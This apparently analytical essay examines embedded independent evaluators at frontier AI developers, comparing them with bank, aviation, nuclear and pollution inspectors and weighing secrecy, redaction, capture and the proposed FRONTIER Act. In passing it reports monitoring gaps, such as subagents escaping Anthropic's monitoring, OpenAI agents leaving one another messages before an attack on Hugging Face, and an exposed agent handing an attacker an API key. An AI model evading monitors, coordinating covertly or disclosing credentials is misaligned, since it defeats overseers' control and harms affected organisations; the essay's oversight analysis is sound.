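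The same belief can make her lenient. If she thinks somebody will build very powerful AI soon, and that the company she inspects is more careful than its competitors, she might conclude that a damaging report would help a less careful company win. She could then play down a finding in the belief that she was protecting safety. Her motive would be closer to the state bank examiners' concern for their local economies than to corruption, and it would be just as hard to detect.

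Shared beliefs can also give both sides the same blind spots. If everyone in the building worries about models that scheme against their developers, they may all pay too little attention to a badly configured server. An evaluator already convinced that AI is dangerous may also read an ambiguous transcript as worse than it is. People who doubt the danger would then have some reason to discount her reports, even the accurate ones.

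### Being asked back

Apollo Research's team at OpenAI knows that the company will soon decide whether to extend the team's four-month placement. The New York Fed examiner who worried about discouraging Goldman's disclosures had much less to fear, because Goldman could not have ended the Fed's presence.

A legal mandate would protect the evaluators' organisation, but it might not protect an individual evaluator. Southwest could not expel the FAA, but a complaint was enough to remove the inspector who had caused it trouble. The inspector general found a similar case at Northwest Airlines. After the airline complained about an experienced inspector, the FAA moved him to office duties and barred him from overseeing the airline on its premises. Some of his safety concerns turned out to be valid. An AI company could likewise complain that an evaluator was rude or didn't understand the technology.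 Some of these complaints would be justified, and the evaluator's employer would find it hard to tell which.

Outsiders could look for leniency by having two organisations judge the same records, much as state and federal examiners rate the same bank. METR and Apollo could try this at OpenAI, since both have agreements with it. But the bank researchers had 15 years of examinations at thousands of banks, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. Suppose METR and Apollo disagreed about 20 incidents, and one was harsher in 13. Two equally strict organisations would split at least that unevenly by chance about a quarter of the time.

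## Could they report on secret models without exposing them?

If METR and Apollo Research both judged the same incidents at OpenAI, two outside organisations would know OpenAI's secrets instead of one. Evaluators need to learn how a company trains its models, what its unreleased models can do and where its monitoring fails. A rival could copy the training method, and an attacker could exploit the monitoring gaps. But the company usually decides what counts as a secret, and it may want to hide a bad result for reasons unrelated to security.

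A few evaluators add little risk of a leak if they are as careful as the company's staff. Suppose each person with access to a company's most sensitive material has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. With 500 such people, the chance of at least one leak is about 39.4%. Adding six equally careful evaluators would raise it to 39.7%. The evaluators' own offices are a bigger worry, because they may hold secrets from several companies, none of which controls the security there.

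### Break-ins at METR

In August, METR (2026) published an account of two of its own security incidents. In one, in March, a researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server. The login check failed silently, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked an agent for an API key, a credential for using a developer's models, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model access. METR was slow to notice, partly because its evaluations normally use a lot of tokens and it was not paying for these tokens.

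In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database containing some output from sensitive models. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered it. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems.

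In February, before these incidents, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality and an animal codename for each unreleased model. Only the researchers evaluating a model could see its output. New staff practised answering awkward questions, and METR warned them that even confirming it had no access to something could reveal information. The separation worked in March, when the stolen key gave access only to public models. It partly failed in May because sensitive data was in a database meant for ordinary data. That failure is a good reason to keep a company's secrets on the company's own systems, though this gives the company more control over the evaluator.

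### From the background check to the notebook

A company would normally begin by checking the evaluator's background, past employers and financial interests. It could then reject her as a security risk because she asks difficult questions. Nuclear inspectors have this problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, must let a country object to individual inspectors. In 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several, which the agency's head said removed about a third of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. An AI company should therefore have to choose from a fixed list of reasons for rejecting an evaluator, and someone else should decide whether the reason applies.

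Next, the company gives her a laptop that it manages. The company can stop her from copying files to a memory stick and can wipe the machine if she loses it, but it can probably also read her draft findings and her messages to her employer. She needs a second device that the company does not control for conversations about how the inspection is going, and she would have to keep company data off it.

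For the most sensitive material, such as model weights or details of a new training method, the company can require the evaluator to work in a locked room without phones or an internet connection. The IAEA similarly lets a country keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, as long as inspectors can come back and examine it again. The locked room protects the documents well, but the evaluator cannot show a puzzling one to a colleague who lacks clearance. If only two people on her team may enter, the rest have to rely on what those two tell them.

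Read-only access lets an inspector look at a company's code and logs without changing them. A thief who stole her password could not sabotage a training run, and the company could not blame her for an outage. Inspectors from the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, can ask a bank for this kind of access to its systems. But to test whether an agent would get past the company's monitors, an inspector also needs a separate environment where she can run models without affecting live systems.

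The ECB's inspectors also have a legal right to take copies of a bank's records. They have this right partly because European law binds them to professional secrecy, even after they leave the job. AI evaluators are bound only by contracts, so a company that suspects a leak must rely mainly on suing them. If a law gave evaluators similar duties and penalties, companies would have less reason to keep every document in a locked room.

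The company will also log what the inspector opens, in case of a leak, and the log can expose the employees who talk to her. If she has coffee with an engineer at ten and opens an obscure incident file at eleven, a manager can guess who told her about it. An independent custodian could hold the log and release it only when there is evidence of a leak. She could also make the log harder to interpret by opening whole folders instead of single files.

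Finally, someone at the company may check her notes before they leave the building. This measure probably weakens her independence the most, because the company learns what she suspects before she has finished investigating and could prepare an innocent explanation or quietly change its practice. The reviewer should belong to the security team, work to a short deadline and remove only material on an agreed list. The ECB lets a bank comment in writing on a draft inspection report, but the inspectors decide the final conclusions.

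Sometimes an inspector can get an answer without seeing the secret information behind it. Around 2000, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on a device for checking plutonium from nuclear weapons. It took measurements behind a barrier and showed only a red or green light, so the inspector learned nothing about the weapon's design. An AI company could provide a tool that shows whether safety research received more than 10% of its computing power last month, without revealing its total computing power. The company would worry that the tool leaked secrets, and the inspector would worry that the company had rigged it, so they would have to examine it together and trace a sample of the computing jobs behind the answer.

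### Time limits on secrets

Publishing a weakness in a monitoring system is much less dangerous once the company has fixed it. In October, METR and Redwood Research published a description of OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on and before July 21. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. A resident inspector could have stayed to check the patches before publication.

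Delaying publication works badly for commercial secrets, because a useful training method may remain valuable for years. And if publication waits until a weakness is fixed, a company can keep the weakness secret by not fixing it. Security researchers often handle this by setting a publication date in advance, commonly 90 days after they tell the company. Evaluators could do the same and allow an extension only if the company explains why it needs more time.

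### Projects with codenames

Companies also compartmentalize secrets, so that people learn only what they need for their work. METR does this with unreleased models, and a developer has even more reason to do it with a valuable research project. Perhaps ten people know the project exists. Other staff can't find its name in any directory they can search, and its members have been told not to discuss it.

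An evaluator with the same access as the company's risk assessors will know about a secret project only if those assessors do. The project can stay hidden from her without anyone lying, because the assessors can truthfully say they have shown her everything they know about, and the project's researchers avoid her just as they avoid everyone else.

The American military's rules on secrecy offer a partial answer. The Pentagon can exempt its most secret programmes from the usual reports to Congress, but it must still tell the chair and the senior opposition member of each relevant committee. A developer could similarly keep a complete register of its compartments and let at least one evaluator read it. She could enter any compartment, but would tell her colleagues only whether she had found a problem. This would rely heavily on one person's judgement and make her an attractive target for spies.

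She could also look for the project in the company's total computing use. If the projects she knows about account for 92% of it, she can ask about the other 8% without knowing any codenames. The company would have to take the total from its hardware records, because if it only added up the projects it had disclosed, those projects would always account for 100%.

METR came close to having such figures at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that its access covered training compute (computing power) in each area of model development. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

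In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had listed compute allocation among the figures embedded evaluators would monitor. Dropping a check hides information more effectively than redacting the result, because it leaves no result to redact. METR could at least tell the public that the check had been dropped.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

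METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, is the best evidence so far of how much an evaluator can report from inside a developer. METR's staff worked on it for a little over eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, though the title mentions only October. About nine of those weeks had passed when Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving METR employee-like access.

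METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the trend that worried Amodei in September. It interviewed staff and examined data on training and headcount, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and the company's forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers described "signs of life".

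Readers can check some of the published case, much of which uses an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. On that index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got only 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

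The index also shows why outsiders need evaluators. As Mowshowitz notes, anyone who looks only at released models can argue that progress has not sped up much apart from one jump. That argument is much harder to make once unreleased models are included.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it. The redacted material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a developer gets from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop the acceleration. That may be the most alarming finding in the assessment, and readers can see little of the analysis behind it.

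Readers also have to rely more on METR's integrity because they can't see the evidence. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR sensibly disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. With an ordinary scientific paper, readers could also check the data to judge whether the conflict had affected the analysis.

### Who controls the black pen

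Anthropic's power to redact has varied between METR assignments. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from an internal company report, without employee-like access. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their review, but it removed nothing, and they kept all their conclusions.

METR explains at the top of the November assessment that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the assessment's findings depended on them. The terms Anthropic announced in October instead limit redactions to preset categories. These include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним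 дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Under these terms, METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

The November assessment probably had broader terms because METR and Anthropic had started it in August. METR's next report should show how much the new limits help. But Anthropic removed nothing from the review over which it had the most formal power, and the evaluators in that review had seen only one document. Deeper access gives a company more to redact, so narrower terms may still leave many gaps.

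METR's freedom to criticise redactions also has limits, and it acknowledges that such criticism could affect its future access to companies. METR had already written in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the need for good relationships influenced how it designed the exercise, including its offer of a "silent exit option" to the companies. METR also decided for itself which cuts were important enough to tell readers about, and called this a subjective judgement. The report omits some interesting supporting details without noting the cuts in the text.

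Anthropic has a safety reason as well as a commercial one for not wanting to help other developers. If METR published where Anthropic's research was getting stuck and which methods had worked, competitors would know where to spend their money, and the whole industry might move faster. Redacting these details also protects Anthropic's lead, so an outsider who cannot see them cannot tell which reason decided a particular case.

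### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Secrecy can soften bad news without anyone publishing a false statement, as the public and private versions of an Anthropic report show. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic sounded less certain in the private version. Its best estimate there was slightly under two, and it suspected the real figure was lower still, but it also considered a figure above two plausible.

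METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, and it is hard to see how saying "roughly two" would have helped a competitor build a better model.

The size of the speedup mattered because Anthropic uses early-warning thresholds to decide when automated research calls for more caution. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed their early-warning threshold.

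This episode supports admitting evaluators, since an outsider with only the public version could not have made the comparison. The November redactions do not seem to have hidden the bad news either. METR still published an alarming conclusion, and Mowshowitz suspects that the redacted evidence would strengthen the case. So the record at Anthropic is better than the amount of redaction suggests, provided METR correctly judged what the redacted evidence meant.

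### Bank examiners' secrets

Bank examiners publish far less than METR. In the United States, an examination report belongs to the regulator, and a bank may not reveal the rating its examiners gave it. The secrecy encourages bankers to be frank and prevents a poor rating from starting a run, in which frightened depositors all withdraw their money at once. AI companies can make the same argument about frankness, but a METR report of a gap in Anthropic's monitoring would not start a bank run.

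Secrecy in banking also protects supervisors from embarrassment. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, which depositors and investors learned only when the Federal Reserve published a review the following month. Earlier publication might have led the bank to fix its problems, or it might have caused the run sooner. American law makes one useful exception by normally requiring regulators to publish their final enforcement orders. Examiners' criticism can therefore stay private while a bank cooperates, but if the bank refuses and receives an order, the public can usually read it.

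The more important difference is who reads the full findings. A bank examiner's report goes to an agency that can act on it, and other officials can check the agency's work. GAO read the OCC's internal files when it reviewed the agency's safeguards against capture, and Senate investigators obtained supervisory records about JPMorgan's losses in London. The public learned a great deal from both inquiries. METR told the public much more about Anthropic than an examiner would publish about a bank, but no public record shows that anyone outside METR and Anthropic has read the complete assessment.

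### A second reader for the full text

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the complete METR report or an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused in a letter on December 4 (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work hard for others to verify, which she called a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. She gave a general reason for the redactions but did not explain each one.

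Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking to receive the report in confidence by December 11. He argued that a good reason not to publish something is no reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee that must judge the risks to the country. Anthropic's stated reason does not apply to the committee, which does not build AI models. Anthropic would have to argue that the committee might leak the report.

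That concern is reasonable, because Members of Parliament and their staff would be reading one of the most commercially valuable documents in the industry, and few of them could judge an estimate of algorithmic progress. Mowshowitz wants the American Congress to see the full report and supports a call to subpoena Anthropic, which would raise the same problem. Anthropic may also fear that if it agrees to one legislature's request, many others will ask.

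A technical reader with security clearance would be a better choice than a committee. She could spend a week in Anthropic's secure room with METR's full text, question the people who wrote it, and leave without any documents. Her visit would add much less exposure than a resident evaluator does. She could then tell the committee whether the hidden evidence supports the published conclusion, and whether Anthropic had removed anything only because it was embarrassing. If she thought AI caused half of the acceleration instead of 80%, she could say so without saying which figures persuaded her.

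Britain's AI Security Institute has suitable staff and already works with Anthropic on model safety and security. It also funds METR, so it would not be completely independent of the group whose work it was checking. An American reader could come from GAO, which has long experience with other agencies' confidential files but would need to hire AI experts. A rival evaluator such as Apollo Research would understand the material sooner, though it might hesitate to criticise METR or a company it hopes to work with.

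METR has proposed sharing sensitive information at different levels with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to PulseAugur. It recognised that companies might then avoid looking for risks they would have to disclose. Giving an evaluator's report a second reader would cause less of this avoidance than requiring companies to disclose whatever they discover, because the evaluator has already looked for the risks. The company could still show the evaluator less next time, and under a voluntary arrangement nobody could stop it.

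## Would anyone act on what they report?

Even a complete report won't prevent harm if the official who receives it does not act. Bank examiners have more power than any evaluator now working inside an AI company, and at Silicon Valley Bank they used it too late.

### The warnings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank mostly served technology companies and their investors. Its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as those customers deposited money, and it put most of the new deposits into long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, the securities lost value and customers began withdrawing. Most of the deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw before others did. On March 9, 2023, they withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on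 March 10.

The Federal Reserve was the bank's main federal supervisor, and it reviewed its own conduct the following month. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, the bank's 31 open supervisory findings were about three times as many as similar banks had. The dates the Federal Reserve published for each finding show that 15 had been open for more than a year, and the oldest dated from June 2019. Supervisors had marked 12 of the 31 as needing immediate attention, and five of those were more than a year old.

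Some of the findings concerned the weaknesses that destroyed the bank. In November 2021, supervisors identified six problems with how it prepared for withdrawals. In May 2022, they told it that its risk management programme was "not effective". Yet they did not lower any of its ratings until August 2022, the first downgrade since at least 2017. They also spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, to address the bank's management and risk controls, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

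Supervisors were even slower to act on interest rate risk. The bank had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, it responded to a breach by changing the assumptions in its model, without reducing the risk. Examiners noticed weaknesses in three successive annual examinations but raised them only as advice. They issued their first formal finding on the subject in November 2022, four months before the bank failed.

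### Waiting for more evidence

The Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had been "too deliberative" and had kept gathering evidence in search of a consensus. Staff in San Francisco had the authority to change a rating but sought agreement from staff in Washington. A recent good rating also made a downgrade harder to justify. In November 2021, the team thought the six problems were fundamental, but some doubted that they could downgrade a bank that had received a satisfactory rating in July.

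The bank had no chief risk officer from April 2022, but supervisors decided not to cite it for this because it was looking for one, according to Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve and FDIC reports*. Supervisors told the Federal Reserve's Board about the bank in February 2023, a month before it failed, but Federal Financial Analytics (2023) notes that the discussion was informational and conveyed no sense of immediate danger.

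An AI company could get the same benefit of the doubt. It might tell an evaluator that it will repair its monitoring system in two weeks, then say the same thing two weeks later.

Officials are tempted to wait for proof because acting too early is embarrassing. Suppose an evaluator thinks a new model has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in damage over the next month, and a month's pause would cost its developer $50 million. The expected damage is $100 million, so pausing is the better choice. An official who acts only when harm is more likely than not would still let the model run. If the official did pause it, nine times out of ten the pause would have prevented nothing, and the company could complain that it had wasted $50 million.

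### Who was to blame

The Federal Reserve put much of the blame on the bank's directors and managers. It also faulted supervisors for underestimating the bank's weaknesses and for not making the bank fix those they had found. The remaining cause was that Congress relaxed the rules for midsize banks in 2018, and the Federal Reserve then lowered its standards and supervised less assertively.

Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to produce more proof, though no written policy required examiners to hold back. In 2021, examiners told Silicon Valley Bank to expect a memorandum about its information technology, but dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

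Some critics think the Federal Reserve made too much of the 2018 law. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own tightening of financial conditions. Bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* argues that the search for consensus had deeper causes than the change of policy. Beim's 2009 report on the New York Fed supports this, since he found the same habit there almost a decade before Congress changed the law.

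The main rival explanation is that examiners focused on the wrong things. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that bank examination had come to resemble management consulting. On this view, supervisors already had plenty of tools but did not use them on the core financial risks, so tougher supervision alone would not help. Even the Federal Reserve accepted that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Post-mortem reports on bank failures highlight supervisory missteps, call for changes* (2023).

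The list of findings gives this explanation some support. Of the 31 findings, 13 were about computer systems, data or information security, six were about preparing for withdrawals, and only one was about interest rates. A bank with that many problems to fix may start with the easy ones. An AI company that receives 31 recommendations from an evaluator may do the same, so the evaluator would do better to name the two that cannot wait until after the next training run.

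American bank supervision has since moved towards this second view. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve published instructions for examiners to focus more on material financial risks and less on procedures and paperwork. It also planned to cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026. Two other bank regulators, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed limiting formal criticism mainly to practices that could do a bank material financial harm.

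Examiners who followed those instructions might have looked at Silicon Valley Bank's securities sooner. But if they must first show that a weakness could do material harm, they may wait longer to act, since the danger in those securities was easy to dismiss until interest rates rose.

### A bug fixed in a day

During METR's pilot in March, Anthropic fixed one serious bug less than 24 hours after METR found it. The bug had left subagents, the helpers that an AI agent starts for part of a task, outside the company's monitoring. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public report describes no formal procedure in case Anthropic had refused to fix the bug.

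So an evaluator with no powers got a result in a day, while supervisors with legal powers failed to deliver a memorandum in seven months. The main reason is probably that fixing the bug took Anthropic little time and nobody there wanted to keep it, whereas Silicon Valley Bank would have had to give up profit, and its senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings. An evaluator who recommended delaying a profitable model would be in a position more like the bank supervisors', but without their powers.

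The company could also end her access. If her contract allowed it, she could then announce that the company had thrown her out. A company preparing to sell shares to the public would want to avoid that publicity. But she could do this only once, and she would no longer see anything inside the company.

Leicht, who wants the White House to secure evaluators' access, accepts that evaluators would have little practical authority beyond what the government asks of them. An evaluator worried about a new swarm of hacking agents could ask an official to intervene. The official would have to decide what to do, and for now could do little more than phone the company. A call might be enough for a small request, but a company asked to abandon its most valuable project would have much more reason to resist.

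### Where to take a finding

An evaluator could take a serious concern to an executive, the company's board, the government or the public:

| Recipient | What they could do | How this could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Senior executive | Delay an experiment the same day | May answer to the people who want it to continue |
| Board or similar body | Overrule the chief executive | May meet too rarely, or hear only what managers choose to report |
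| Government | Investigate, and order changes if the law allows | May hesitate, or act for political reasons |
| Public | Press the company and lawmakers to respond | May see only a redacted report, months later |

Charnock and colleagues would use the first three in that order. A named executive responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, would have to review every finding. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The government would hear of a concern only in exceptional cases, when the company's own procedures had failed, and would then receive a largely unredacted report. The paper leaves this step for later because companies may refuse to admit evaluators who can report them to the authorities.

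It makes sense for an evaluator to report first to an executive, who can act quickly. OpenAI approved the restart of its experiments on July 7, two days after its own agents caused an outage. Only someone inside the company could realistically have delayed that decision. But the executive who receives the report may have helped set the schedule, so the evaluator needs the right to go over her head without asking permission.

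A board has more power but may know less. Silicon Valley Bank's managers did not give the full board adequate information, and they did not properly highlight the bank's growing shortage of ready cash until November 2022. An evaluator who can write to the directors herself avoids that problem, but she cannot make them care. The bank's directors put short-term profits ahead of managing risk and often treated supervisors' findings as a compliance exercise.

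Publication can make it harder for directors to ignore a finding. Charnock and colleagues want the company to publish which recommendations it accepts, a timetable for carrying them out and its reasons for rejecting the rest. If the company later has the kind of accident an evaluator warned about, customers, courts and journalists will be able to read its written refusal, so it might think harder before refusing. But it might also accept every recommendation and do little, so the evaluator has to check whether each repair works.

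The evaluator's own managers might still tell her to drop the matter, as Segarra's did at the New York Fed. Charnock and colleagues therefore want her to have whistleblower protection against both the company and her employer. That protection is a last resort, since an evaluator who uses it will probably not get another posting.

### Capture by politicians

The Commerce Department's testing center, now called CAISSI, is the obvious federal office to receive a warning about a frontier model. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News described the center's informal reporting to the White House, relying on two former government officials who spoke anonymously.

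CAISI was already weak. In April, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now also the center's acting director. In August, Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its research. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At the $500,000 per person assumed earlier for government supervisors, that would pay for 20 people, enough to staff the Federal Reserve team that supervises one large bank.

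Politicians can capture a regulator, though most writing about capture is about companies doing so. A president who wants American AI companies to grow quickly may not welcome a report that their newest model is dangerous, and one who has quarrelled with a particular company may be too eager to accept such a report about it. Critics who spoke to the Associated Press worried mainly that the government might alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the industry. Others argued that working closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

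An elected government is entitled to decide that a risk is worth taking, but it should hear the evidence first, and the public needs a way to learn what that evidence was. CAISSI no longer provides one, and other federal work on AI is also hard to see. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a new process for advanced models, with many details still confidential.

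Staff can yield to political pressure without being ordered to. The Federal Reserve's staff dropped their 2021 memorandum because of what they thought policymakers wanted. CAISSI's staff have seen a director lose his job within days, so they have at least as much reason to guess what policymakers want.

In June, a House committee advanced a bill to write CAISSI into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has also called for a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). A law would make CAISSI harder to abolish, but the president's appointees could still run it.

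### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The most detailed American proposal for acting on evaluators' findings is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House with four colleagues on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September, it was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). No AI bill that cleared a committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

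OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that others in the industry objected to the auditing and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require each of the largest developers to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The requirement would cover developers that had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. Unlike the auditors that Illinois will require, verifiers would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough as well as whether it follows them. They would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would examine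 internal use as well as public releases.

The verifier would report at least every six months, to the company and the government at the same time, so the company could not negotiate a softer version first. Within 14 days, the company would have to describe how it was carrying out the recommended corrections. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether those steps were adequate, and the government would get that opinion too. A redacted version of the report would be public within 30 days.

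This would make revoking access much less useful, because a developer that got rid of one verifier would need another, and the government would already have the first one's reports. A verifier would also have a reason to report problems, because it could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient correction that the company failed to make. But verifiers might protect themselves by recommending everything they could think of, which would leave the government with more lists like the one at Silicon Valley Bank.

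The bill is less clear about what happens when a company's answer is inadequate. A company that denied access or failed to respond could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't specify when corrective action would be mandatory, leaving that to later regulations. If those regulations were weak, a company could reply on time, promise too little and continue as before.

A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, without advance notice if the danger was urgent enough. A final order would last 90 days and could continue only with a new finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

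The bill has safeguards against a Secretary who stops a model out of spite. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days, and a court could overturn a final order. The bill has much less protection against a Secretary who does nothing. The Secretary "may" issue an order but need not, and could overrule the Commerce official who oversees the verifiers. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The decision would therefore belong to one political appointee, whom the president can dismiss.

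State attorneys general could choose to receive the verifiers' reports and could sue companies that broke the verification rules, so one administration could not keep every warning to itself. But they could not use the emergency powers to halt a model, and the bill would prevent states from imposing their own new duties on frontier developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting.

The emergency powers would probably not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. The bill sets the same high threshold for catastrophic risk as the state laws do. On July 5, a verifier at OpenAI could have pointed only to an outage and some agents leaving each other messages. If this had changed her view of OpenAI's precautions, she would have had seven days to send a supplemental report, and OpenAI would have had another seven to reply. She could have moved faster, but the bill would not have required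 her to report before the agents attacked on July 11.

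## Which design features answer which failures

Bank and nuclear regulators have spent decades trying to prevent failures like these. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills lists eight measures that an AI supervisor could borrow from them:

- rotate supervisors between companies at least every five years
- do some of the traditional on-site work elsewhere
- make supervisors wait several years before joining a company they supervised
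- carry out more horizontal examinations
- divide responsibility among overlapping agencies
- have other organisations review the supervisors' work
- hire people who think differently from one another
- appoint a devil's advocate

These remedies mostly address capture. They would do less about a company that hides an experiment or an official who ignores a report. The list also leaves out stopping the inspected company from choosing and paying its own inspector. That change matters more for private evaluators than for the officials Wills has in mind, and it has the best evidence of any remedy because researchers have tested it in a randomised experiment.

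### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to get a private audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Under the original rules, the factory chose and paid the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happened when someone else chose and paid the auditor.

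The old system already limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same factory, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

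1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, which averaged 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

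Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in their smoke. The engineers repeated the measurements and found that only 41% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. So the improvement did not come just from attracting better auditors.

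The factories also cut their pollution by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from a research network that tests anti-poverty policies. The dirtiest factories accounted for almost all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This matches how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports apparently changed a factory's behaviour only when the factory expected a serious penalty. Voluntary evaluators at AI companies could not rely on that threat.

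The experiment combined all four parts, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings. And if factories still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would keep getting work.

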